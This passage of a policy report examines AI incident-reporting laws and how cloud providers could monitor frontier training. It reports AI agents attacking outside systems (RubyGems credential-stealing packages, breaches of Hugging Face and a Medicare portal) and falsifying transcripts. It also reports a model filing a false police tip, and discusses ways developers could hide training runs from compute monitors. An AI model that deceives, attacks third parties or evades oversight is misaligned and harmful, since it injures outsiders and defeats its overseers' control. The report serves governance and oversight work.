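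SB 53 probably did not require a report. Nobody died or was injured, and nothing on the public record suggests damage close to $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. The falsified transcripts are some evidence of deception, and the exception for tests of deception might not have covered them, because OpenAI was testing hacking. But OpenAI would still have had to conclude that the behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. It is also not public whether the internal model exceeded California's compute threshold.

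New York's law was not yet in force, and it would probably have made no difference, since its list of incidents closely follows California's. The bill the legislature first passed in 2025 was better suited to this case. It covered a model acting on its own without a user's request and critical failures of a developer's controls, if either showed an increased risk of critical harm. The state dropped those categories when it adopted California's definitions.

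### RubyGems and Medicare

Two other incidents suggest that the circumstances, more than the law, may have led OpenAI to make its report to the AI Office. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry from which programmers download software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. In June, its agents breached the Medicare portal, a government health site run by Services Australia. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about that breach.

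The RubyGems incident is legally hard to distinguish from the Hugging Face breach. In both cases OpenAI's agents attacked an outside organisation's computers, and the Commission's guidelines count sufficiently serious cyberattacks as serious breaches. OpenAI could argue that planting malicious packages is less serious than breaking into a company's servers, and neither the guidelines nor the Code gives a test to settle this. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the duty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident. The incidents also differ because Hugging Face had already announced its breach, so OpenAI had little to gain by staying silent about it.

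The Medicare case depends on similar questions. A health portal is more likely than Hugging Face to count as critical infrastructure, but the Act requires a "serious and irreversible disruption" of it, and a break-in can leave the service running normally. The Act does not expressly limit serious incidents to those in Europe, though a developer might argue that it should. Neither case seems to fit California's categories, because no one has reported an injury. Australia eventually found out from OpenAI, after 84 days according to TechRadar.

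Both incidents should be reportable. An agent that steals credentials from a software registry can reach the many companies that rely on that registry. A regulator that knew about the RubyGems incident in May could have asked OpenAI, before the Hugging Face breach in July, how it contained its tests. That would have required OpenAI to detect the RubyGems incident quickly.

### A false tip to the police

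On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone matching a description near the scene. The model had been trying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic had instructed it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms. A spam filter caught the tip, so it never reached an investigator.

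Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

The table below applies each reporting deadline to this incident, on the assumption that telling the police would have been enough to meet it. It includes the existing rules, a 48-hour deadline that a panel of experts has recommended to California, and a seven-day deadline proposed in a bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas.

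| Deadline, counted from discovery | Last day to report | Notice on 7 October |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours (proposed in California) | 30 September | 7 days late |
| 72 hours (New York) | 1 October | 6 days late |
| 5 days (the Code, for cybersecurity breaches) | 3 October | 4 days late |
| 7 days (Moran's bill) | 5 October | 2 days late |
| 15 days (California now) | 13 October | 6 days early |

Anthropic would have met California's present deadline of 15 days from discovery, even though the police heard about the tip 81 days after the model sent it. A developer that found the tip the next day and took 20 days to report it would have been five days late, although the police would have known 60 days sooner. A shorter deadline would not have helped much, since even with a 48-hour limit the police would have heard on day 74, only a week sooner.

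It is better to count a reporting deadline from when the developer discovers an incident than from when it happens, and to add a separate duty to look for incidents. If the deadline ran from the incident itself, Anthropic would have missed a 15-day deadline on 2 August, eight weeks before it knew of the tip. A developer that found an old incident in its records would already be in breach, and would have a reason to hide it. To make developers look for incidents, the law could, for instance, require them to check the records of every test with internet access within two weeks. Each incident report should also state when the incident happened and when the developer first held the evidence, so that a regulator can tell slow detection from slow reporting.

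Developers seem to find more incidents when they look, and in Anthropic's case the law's deadlines played no part. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found three break-ins. The earliest, from April, had gone undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar. The review covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed another batch. Anthropic came across that batch in August while gathering material for METR, SecurityWeek reports, and found a fourth break-in, from January.

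Anthropic probably did not have to report the false tip to a regulator. The tip probably falls outside California's reporting rules because nobody was hurt and the model deceived the police rather than its developer. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, so it may fall below the compute threshold. The tip probably falls outside Europe's rules too, because the model did not break into anything and a tip that went to a spam folder did no serious harm to a person or property. A false accusation that led to an arrest could be grave, but the law would still treat it as a question of injury or rights after the event.

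### Better definitions and near-misses

LawAI has proposed amendments to SB 53 that would make certain events reportable as soon as they occur, whether or not they cause harm. These are unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, and damage to or disruption of critical infrastructure. An engineer can check whether a model left its test network without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The amendments would also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents and let California's Office of Emergency Services add categories without waiting for the legislature. They would attach reporting duties to the developer, whatever the size of the model.

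The number of reports could be a problem. During training, models often find shortcuts their developers did not intend, and some of these bypass a control. If a developer ran 10 million training tasks a month and the model bypassed a control in one out of every 10,000, the developer would have 1,000 events to report each month. The authorities would learn nothing new from most of them. A legislature could require individual reports only when a model reaches an outside system, gains access to weights or disables monitoring, and monthly totals for everything else.

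Reporting duties should also cover near-misses. If an agent escapes from its test network and a firewall happens to stop it, nobody is harmed, but the developer learns that the network leaks. Reports of many near-misses would show which controls keep failing, which a single accident can't. For example, 30 of 50 reports might involve the same kind of misconfigured gateway. Hoefer (2026) makes this argument in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, citing a paper by GovAI, a think tank, that recommends extending reporting rules to near-misses and encouraging companies to report early and candidly.

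Near-miss reports are most useful if other developers can learn from them. California can pass an incident report to the federal government and certain state agencies, but not to another developer with the same weakness. The public gets only combined figures once a year. LawAI's proposal would let the state send confidential alerts to developers and publish anonymised findings.

### Which of the new measures are binding?

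On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to consult experts and recommend changes to California's AI laws. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) calls for advice on, among other things, widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The Hugging Face breach is an example of the kind of incident the state means, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The order does not itself change what a developer must report.

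The resulting report appeared in November. It recommends wider incident reporting and cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Its members could introduce new bills from 7 December.

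The federal government has also moved quickly, but without passing a law. In October, President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and fix any harm. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI.) The task force called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that it did not specify how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to a company that did not report. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, later said it was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Its recommendations are due by about 1 February 2027. Without a statute, the demand is not a legal reporting duty, though developers may well obey it in the meantime because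 the government is a large customer and can put pressure on them in other ways.

On 16 October, the federal standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA published ten recommended practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator has imposed, even if nobody outside the company is affected. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that "uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker told the agent to take, for instance through commands hidden in a web page.

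This definition fits the Hugging Face breach much better than the laws in California or Europe do. It is less clear whether it fits the false tip. Anthropic had set the model to work on web pages and had not forbidden it to fill in forms, but lying to the police surely went beyond the implicit limits of the task. The agencies ask developers to share details of control incidents and near-misses and, where appropriate, to inform the public as early as feasible. Both requests are voluntary, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* makes clear, but developers must still meet any separate legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA.

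Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would impose a federal reporting duty on developers of the most capable models, which the Commerce Department would designate. Developers would have seven days from discovery to report events such as the theft of weights or a model's attempt to resist shutdown. They would also have to report dangerous capabilities, such as evidence that a model could speed up the development of more powerful AI without human help. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a two-stage process in which a developer files a first report and adds to it later. This makes a short deadline more reasonable, because a company rarely understands an incident within a week.

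| Measure | What it would do about reporting | Binding on developers in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order N-9-26 | Asked state agencies to recommend a wider definition | No |
| California's November recommendations | Widen reporting; 48-hour deadline | No, the legislature would have to act |
| Task force's demand | Immediate disclosure | No statute or penalty identified |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Sharing of control incidents and near-misses | No, voluntary |
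| Moran's bill | Reports within seven days | No, Congress has not passed it |
| LawAI's and GovAI's proposals | Wider definitions; near-misses | No |

California could pass the 48-hour deadline before the other measures, because it is simple and sounds tough. But without a wider definition, the deadline would apply to almost nothing that happened in 2026, and without a duty to look for incidents, it would mostly cut a few days from the end of a delay that lasts months.

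### Candour and lawsuits

A good incident report describes what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer points out that the reports most useful for preventing future incidents may also be the most useful to someone suing over a past one. Lawsuits are a realistic worry. A non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, a case OpenAI calls "completely without merit". In November, California's attorney general also sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. Company lawyers who read about these cases will probably advise engineers to write less down.

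Aviation encourages people to report safety problems by limiting the penalties they face. Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation workers have been able to send confidential reports of unsafe events to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and airlines must notify investigators of accidents.

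The comparison with pilots supports protecting near-miss reports, but it is weaker for incidents that harm outsiders. A pilot gains very little from a mistake, but an AI developer may have saved money by running a risky test without enough containment. If reporting an incident cancelled the developer's liability, it could keep saving that money and file a report whenever something went wrong. Hugging Face, for example, would then bear the cost of OpenAI's mistake.

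A narrower protection would bar courts and regulators from using the report as evidence but let them use the logs and other records behind it. A victim could still prove its case, and the developer would lose nothing by describing the failure frankly. This works only if the records survive, so LawAI's proposal that developers preserve evidence for five years is important. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a House Republican bill, would apply a similar idea to investigations. It would create a board to find the causes of major cyber incidents, and nobody would face liability based on its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

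Europe offers less protection. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests the AI Office could go further by treating companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and monitoring them rather than fining them. That would be a useful incentive, but the AI Office would need another source of information, such as a company's own staff, to know whether the company had reported everything. Aviation's system protects individuals, and California's panel wants to extend the state's protection for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees. An engineer who thinks managers are ignoring an incident could then report it without relying on the company.

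### Reports from outside the developer

Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI knew who was responsible, which suggests that victims can be a useful source of reports. But many victims notice nothing. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in a spam folder for 81 days without knowing that an AI had written it. Anthropic's models also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website between May and August, and the department appears to have learned where they came from only when Anthropic told it. A voluntary channel for victims makes more sense than a duty to report, which would require every organisation with a web form to work out which strange messages came from AI agents.

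Victims also need to receive reports. Under all three laws in the first table, reports go to an authority, and none of the laws gives the affected organisation a general right to hear from the developer. Data-breach laws may give it that right when personal information is involved. TechRadar makes a similar complaint about the federal practices. About half of the incidents in its count reached an outside party, but the practices are addressed to organisations that train, test or deploy agents, and hardly any of the victims were doing any of these when the agents reached them. A duty to warn known victims within 48 hours of discovery would matter more to them than a report to a state office, because they could then change passwords or check for damage.

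Deployers are better placed than victims to report AI incidents because they know they are using AI. A developer's deadline starts only when it learns of the event, so if only developers have a duty to report, a wrong dose that only the hospital noticed might never be reported. The simplest remedy is for the hospital to tell its software supplier, and for the supplier to tell the developer if the model might have caused the error.

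Cloud providers and outside evaluators may notice other signs, such as a burst of attacks from machines that a developer has rented for a test. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a NIST workshop in May 2026, with more than 400 participants, identified a need for clearer contract terms on when vendors must notify their customers of an incident. The workshop's discussion of vendors' responsibilities included cloud providers. Such a notice would go to the developer rather than a regulator, but it would still help, because the developer could no longer claim not to have discovered the incident, and the time limit for its own report would begin to run.

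## What can cloud providers see, check and stop?

A regulator that wants to know how a developer trained its model mostly has to ask the developer. But many developers rent their computing power, and the companies that supply it have their own records of who used how many chips and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers act as intermediaries between regulators and AI companies. Developers would keep their existing duties, and providers would help check that they meet them. The proposal covers only customers that use enough computing power to train or run frontier models, which excludes nearly all of a cloud provider's customers.

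### Four roles

As a securer, a provider protects the models on its machines. For example, it keeps its servers' firmware up to date so that an intruder can't use a known flaw to copy a customer's weights. Heim and colleagues think good existing practice is probably enough against opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not against state-backed hackers. The customer has to take precautions too, because the provider's guards and firewalls won't stop a thief who has an employee's password.

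A provider acting as a record keeper logs how many chips each large customer used and when. If a dangerous model appeared and nobody admitted to making it, investigators could look up who had rented enough computing power to train it.

A cloud provider acting as a verifier compares what customers claim with what they do. For example, if a customer says it is training several small models, the provider would check whether the chips are all working on one large model.

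A cloud provider acting as an enforcer restricts access to its chips. For example, if the law required developers to notify the government of a large training run, the provider could refuse to supply the chips until the customer proved it had done so.

Heim and colleagues compare these roles with the existing legal duties of banks and airlines. Banks keep records, verify customers' identities and act against illicit payments. Airlines maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse some people boarding. These examples show that governments can give private companies this kind of work. But a bank can see where a payment goes and an airline can X-ray a bag, while a cloud provider does not normally look inside a customer's job, so it has to infer from the outside what the customer is doing.

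### Training or inference?

The table, based on Heim and colleagues' survey of the data that providers hold, lists what a provider could learn from each kind.

| Data | What a provider could learn from it | Does it have the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Bills: type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Yes |
| Readings from the whole cluster: power, traffic between machines | Which machines are working together, and probably whether they are training a model | Yes |
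| Readings from each machine: how busy its chips and memory are | A closer estimate of the computing done | Some providers do |
| The customer's code and data | Which data it trained on and which tests it ran | No, by design |

Workload classification means working out whether a job is training, inference (running a trained model to answer requests) or something unrelated to AI, such as a weather simulation. In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of data passing between machines and little internet traffic. A public chatbot should look different, since demand changes during the day and every request comes from outside. In six interviews, cloud companies told the researchers that they often already measure chip use and network traffic to improve their services.

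Heim and colleagues cite an early classifier that told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy, using data from an MIT computing system. They warn that real customers use more varied software and hardware, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent company to a regulator. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed designing a classifier that customers could not fool as an unsolved problem.

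*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) presents a classifier that detects training from measurements that don't reveal the customer's code or data. The researchers ran about 1,400 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip and recorded nine measurements every second, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. The classifier was 98.2% accurate at distinguishing training from other jobs, and it wrongly flagged about 3% of the other jobs as training.

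The method works partly because training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. In inference, the computer runs the text through the model once. In training, it must also work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as much computation as the first pass.

Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds trying to fool the classifier, retraining it after each one. It detected only 43–87% of the hardest disguises it had not been trained on, which came from an attacker who had studied its inner workings. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised jobs that used several chips at once, the case closest to frontier training. But these tests used machines with at most eight chips, so they are only weak evidence about a run on 50,000 chips.

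Even a false-alarm rate of 3% can mean that most alarms are wrong. If a provider has 1,000 large jobs in a month and 20 of them are training runs, the classifier will flag nearly all 20, along with about 30 of the other 980. Rahman and Tajdari point out that users can adjust the classifier's sensitivity, and they expect regulators to prefer more alarms and providers to prefer fewer. If a law left this choice to providers, they would probably miss more training runs.

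The readings must also be genuine. In an ordinary rental, the provider controls the system underneath the customer's software, but a customer who rents whole machines can run all the software on them. The provider can still measure power and network traffic from outside, though these measurements are less informative than readings from every chip.

### Counting the operations

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computation a customer has done. The simplest method needs little more than the bill:

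operations = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a job achieves, since chips spend some of their time waiting for data. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a developer rents 50,000 of them and achieves 40% utilisation, the sum is:

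50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁹) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days

So the developer reaches the threshold in the American state laws after about two months. Heim and colleagues estimate that it would take more computing, with 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. That is about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations by this formula, so they presumably assumed a slower speed or left a margin.

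The provider knows the number of chips and days but has to estimate the utilisation. If actual utilisation was 30%, the same 58 days produced only 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. If it was 100%, which no real job achieves, the developer passed the threshold after 23 days. The total also depends on the number format, because Rahman lists an H100 as about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. From the bill alone, the provider can therefore tell that a customer may have crossed the threshold, but not whether it did. Readings of how busy the chips were would narrow the range.

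Now suppose the developer does the first half of the training with one provider, then copies the partly trained weights to a second provider and finishes training there.

| | Chips | Days | Operations | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run with one provider | 50,000 | 58 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | Yes, just |
| First half, provider A | 50,000 | 29 | 5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Second half, provider B | 50,000 | 29 | 5 × 10²⁵ | No |

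If a developer splits a run between two cloud providers so that each part is below the threshold, it still has all its legal duties, because the state laws count the total. But if the developer hides the run, neither provider's records will show that the total exceeded the threshold.

Heim and colleagues reply that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computation as the last. If the threshold were set just above existing models, a developer would need more than ten large providers to hide a next-generation model. This is a good answer for very large runs, since 2 × 10²⁷ operations would take at least 20 providers, but it doesn't work for a model that only just exceeds the threshold, as in the example.

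*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026; Fist also co-wrote the original proposal) offers a better answer, in which providers record the rate of computation as well as the total, and pool their records. A developer wants its model within about 18 months, because a later one would be out of date. Regulators could therefore set a threshold rate so low that anyone staying under it would need at least three years to train a frontier model. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be about 10¹⁸ operations per second, or roughly 2,600 H100s at 40% utilisation. Each provider in the example would record about 20 times that rate and flag the customer at once. A shared body could then add together the two halves of the training run.

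Seferis and Fist argue from stated assumptions and did not test their method on real cloud records. The method requires providers to identify customers well enough to notice when two accounts belong to the same company, and to share information about them. Providers do only part of this today. The method would also flag many innocent customers. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 2,600 H100s for a year costs about $46 million, which a company could easily spend on running a popular product. Seferis and Fist accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer hidden runs. That is reasonable if the provider responds to an alarm by asking the customer a few questions, but not if it suspends the customer.

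They also suggest that disguises have limits, because a customer who adds fake activity to make training look like something else only increases the computation used. A provider that counts all computation, whatever it looks like, will still see a large total.

### Proving what happened inside

A cloud provider can't tell from bills or hardware readings what data a customer trained on or whether the customer ran a safety test. Two training runs of the same size can look identical to the provider even if one used virology papers and the other used novels. The provider could find out by reading the customer's code and data, but Heim and colleagues reject this because customers rely on providers not to look.

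Confidential computing might provide some of this information without exposing the rest. It uses a trusted execution environment, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes as hardware in the processor that shields a computation from everything else on the same machine. Customers usually use it to keep their data secret from the cloud provider. But the hardware can also sign a statement about what it ran, and the customer can show that statement to others.

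A developer could use this to prove that it had tested a model for knowledge of weapons. Under the method described in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the developer would supply its encrypted weights and an evaluator would supply encrypted questions. The hardware would decrypt them only for a program that both parties had approved. The program would run the test and sign the score and a digital fingerprint of the model (a short code calculated from the weights). A regulator could check the signature without seeing the weights or the questions. Before the developer put the model into service, the provider could check that its fingerprint matched the tested model's. A fine-tuned version would have a different fingerprint and need a new test.

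The signature proves that the test ran and what the score was, but not that the test was any good. A developer could also run ten tests and submit the best result, unless someone else chose the test. Showing that a developer did not use a particular dataset is even harder, because the signed record would have to cover the whole training run.

Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that providers could not yet verify such details without seeing code or data. Parts of the technique have since come into use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a way to run safety benchmarks in trusted hardware so that outsiders can verify the results without access to the model. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation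 Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure has a confidential service for running language models that publishes which versions of the model and its software it has approved.

The technique is still far from covering frontier models. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review from September, found no documented service of this kind from Anthropic or OpenAI, and Google did not offer it through the interface for its Gemini models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet work across several chips at once, though Nvidia had said a later generation would support this. If that limit still holds, it affects testing as well as training. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so running it even once would take at least 13 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of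 memory each. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also concludes that the approach is workable for smaller models now but not for the largest.

Everyone involved also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, as *Attestable Audits* acknowledges. Researchers have demonstrated practical attacks on some trusted execution environments, and a developer that could forge a signature could use it to fake a safety test result.

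### Chips without an independent provider

Several leading developers own their data centres, so they would be checking themselves. Heim and colleagues compare this to a corporation that runs its own bank, and suggest direct inspections, whistleblower schemes and rules on how such companies operate. They also suggest extra scrutiny of pairs of companies with close financial ties, such as OpenAI and Microsoft or Anthropic and Amazon, because both sides gain if the developer moves quickly. A provider's checks are therefore less reliable for some of the largest developers than for those that rent from a company with no stake in their success.

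Rahman and Tajdari's classifier could in principle let a regulator monitor a developer's own data centre. The developer would control all the software there, so the chips would need to produce tamper-resistant readings and sign them so that nobody could replace them on the way to the regulator. The monitoring program would need similar protection. Rahman and Tajdari assumed these safeguards were in place and did not test them.

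A developer might also avoid large providers by spreading training over many small sites. Rahman's model suggests that such a run could pass existing thresholds, though the cost rises steeply as the run approaches 10²⁶ operations. Rahman recommends measures including registers of AI chip owners, whistleblower programmes and inspections, most of which governments would have to run. The danger is mostly theoretical for now, as the largest published run using the relevant low-communication methods took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about 0.5% of the American threshold.

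Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that training could be harder to detect and shut down if it is spread over several clusters or done by a community whose members contribute their own computers. With a community, a provider may have no single customer to identify or cut off.

### Capability the count can miss

Developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the developer trains it on the attempts that succeed. Generating the attempts is inference, so a provider may not recognise it as part of training. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for initial training and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, including 3 × 10²⁵ to generate the attempts. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, but a provider that leaves out the attempts will count only 8 × 10²⁵. The state laws presumably count the attempts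 too.

One solution is to count all of a customer's computing as possible training until the customer explains it. Heim and colleagues note that the total is always an upper limit on any single job. But for a company that also runs a popular chatbot, that limit will be far too high to be useful, so the provider will have to rely on the company's explanation and check whether it fits the readings.

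The training threshold also leaves out the computing that a finished model uses to reason for longer, which Rahman notes can have the same effect as more training. The provider can see that a customer is doing a lot of inference, which gives some idea of how many copies of a model are running and how fast. But it may struggle to tell whether 10,000 chips are answering homework questions or running agents that search for software flaws. Regulators could require customers to declare the purpose of their largest inference jobs, as they might for training. The provider could then check for obvious contradictions, such as a supposed public chatbot with hardly any internet traffic.

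Models that need little computing are the hardest for cloud providers to detect. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. On that trend, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. At the prices in the earlier cost estimate, training it would cost about $5 million instead of $140 million. Seferis and Fist would keep lowering the thresholds to match, but each reduction would cover more customers and cause more false alarms. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes so little computing that no useful threshold would detect it.

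Heim and colleagues reply that new abilities and the risks they bring are likely to appear first in models that need a lot of computing. If so, monitoring large runs gives governments some warning before models that need less computing gain the same abilities. The warning helps only if someone tests the large model for dangerous abilities and acts on the results, and a cloud provider can do neither from its billing records.

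### Performing a duty and checking it

A cloud provider can perform duties that concern its own buildings, machines and accounts, but it can at most check the developer's work on duties that concern the model.

| Duty | What a cloud provider could do |
|---|---|
| Protect weights from theft | Perform it for buildings, servers and networks; the customer must secure its own accounts and staff |
| Keep records of large customers' computing | Perform it |
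| Cut off a customer when a regulator orders it | Perform it |
| State how much compute a model took | Check the developer's figure, if the providers involved share records |
| Notify the government of a training run | Check that the developer has done so |
| Test a model for dangerous capabilities | Check that a particular test ran, once confidential computing works for large models |
| Decide whether a model is safe enough to release | Neither perform nor check it |
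| Report incidents | Report what is visible from outside, such as attacks coming from rented machines |

The developer should remain responsible for everything the provider can only check. Otherwise a developer could argue that its provider had seen the figures and raised no objection. The provider should answer for its own tasks, such as keeping accurate records and reporting any mismatch it finds.

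Heim and colleagues want to keep verification separate from enforcement. A provider that finds a mismatch may stay quiet to keep a customer worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If the law punishes it for missing violations, it may instead cut off innocent customers to be safe. So it is better for the provider to report the mismatch and for a regulator to decide what to do, except when an attack is under way and someone has to act immediately.

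Cutting off access is also imprecise. A provider can close an account or switch off particular machines, but Heim and colleagues say it cannot currently single out one model without seeing the customer's code or data. If a developer trained a new model and ran an old one from the same account, closing the account could also shut down the hospital's assistant in the earlier example. It might not end the training either, because developers save copies of the weights as they go. A developer that lost access in week six could resume from week five's copy with another provider, unless the regulator had warned the other providers too.

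## What have governments required of cloud providers, and should they require more?

Cloud providers could check much more than any government has yet asked them to. Since 2023 the United States has tried several times to give them AI-related duties. Only one of these attempts is in force, a federal rule of November 2026 that limits which foreign companies can rent advanced chips in data centres outside the country. The rule is strict, but it exists to keep computing power from China and other rivals, and none of its requirements concern model safety.

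### A proposal borrowed from banking

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed applying banks' know-your-customer checks to anyone who rents enough computing power to train a frontier model. The provider would collect the customer's registration documents and the names of its directors and owners, check them against government registries, and ask in general terms what the computing was for. It would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, for example because the source of their money was unclear. The government could then order the provider to stop serving them.

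The checks would apply at a threshold of total operations, initially set at roughly the number used to train models like GPT-4. A provider often can't know in advance how much computing a customer will use, so it would keep a running count, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, the developer in the earlier example with 50,000 H100 chips would set off the first warning after 29 days and the second after 46. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

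Egan and Heim's best argument is that a rental is reversible. Once a chip has left the country, the seller can't recall it or control what the buyer does with it, whereas a cloud provider can cut a customer off at any time. They therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers and would have required a licence only for large rentals to organisations on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. They also mention in a footnote that identity checks could stop an AI agent from renting computers to make copies of itself, because the agent would not be a legal entity. An agent attempting this seems more likely after the incidents of 2026.

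### Foreign customers and large clusters

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 took up part of this idea. It directed the Commerce Department to write a rule requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. It also required any company that acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report the cluster's location and computing power to the government. The initial threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s running at full speed.

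Commerce proposed its rule on foreign customers in January 2024. The proposal also drew on an order from President Trump's first term, which aimed to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. Providers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however little computing the customer used, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. Since a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, the burden would have extended well beyond AI. Yet the proposal left out American customers, whose training runs could be just as dangerous. President Biden's executive order relied on American developers to report their own runs.

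Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025.

California's SB 1047 did cover domestic customers. It applied to operators of clusters above the same 10²⁰ threshold whenever a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. Operators had to record who the customer was, how it paid and why it wanted the computing, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. They also had to be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models.

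SB 1047 probably came closer than any other American bill to giving cloud providers their own AI safety duties, because it was meant to prevent catastrophes and its cloud provisions applied regardless of the customer's nationality. Governor Newsom did not cite the cloud provisions as a reason for his veto, but the legislature left them out of SB 53 a year later.

### Renting a chip that you may not buy

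The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but for years those companies could rent the same chips elsewhere. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). After the bureau tightened its controls on chip sales in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips, according to National Law Review (2026). Data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

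The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by letting the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. It would not itself require cloud providers to check anyone. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and a Senate version has sponsors from both parties. It had not become law by mid-November. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

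### Who needs a licence under the November 2026 rule

BIS issued its rule without waiting for the bill. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is an "interim final rule", so companies must comply while the bureau considers whether to change it.

A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to restricted companies. Being aware that this is highly probable counts as knowing. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The bureau decides applications case by case.

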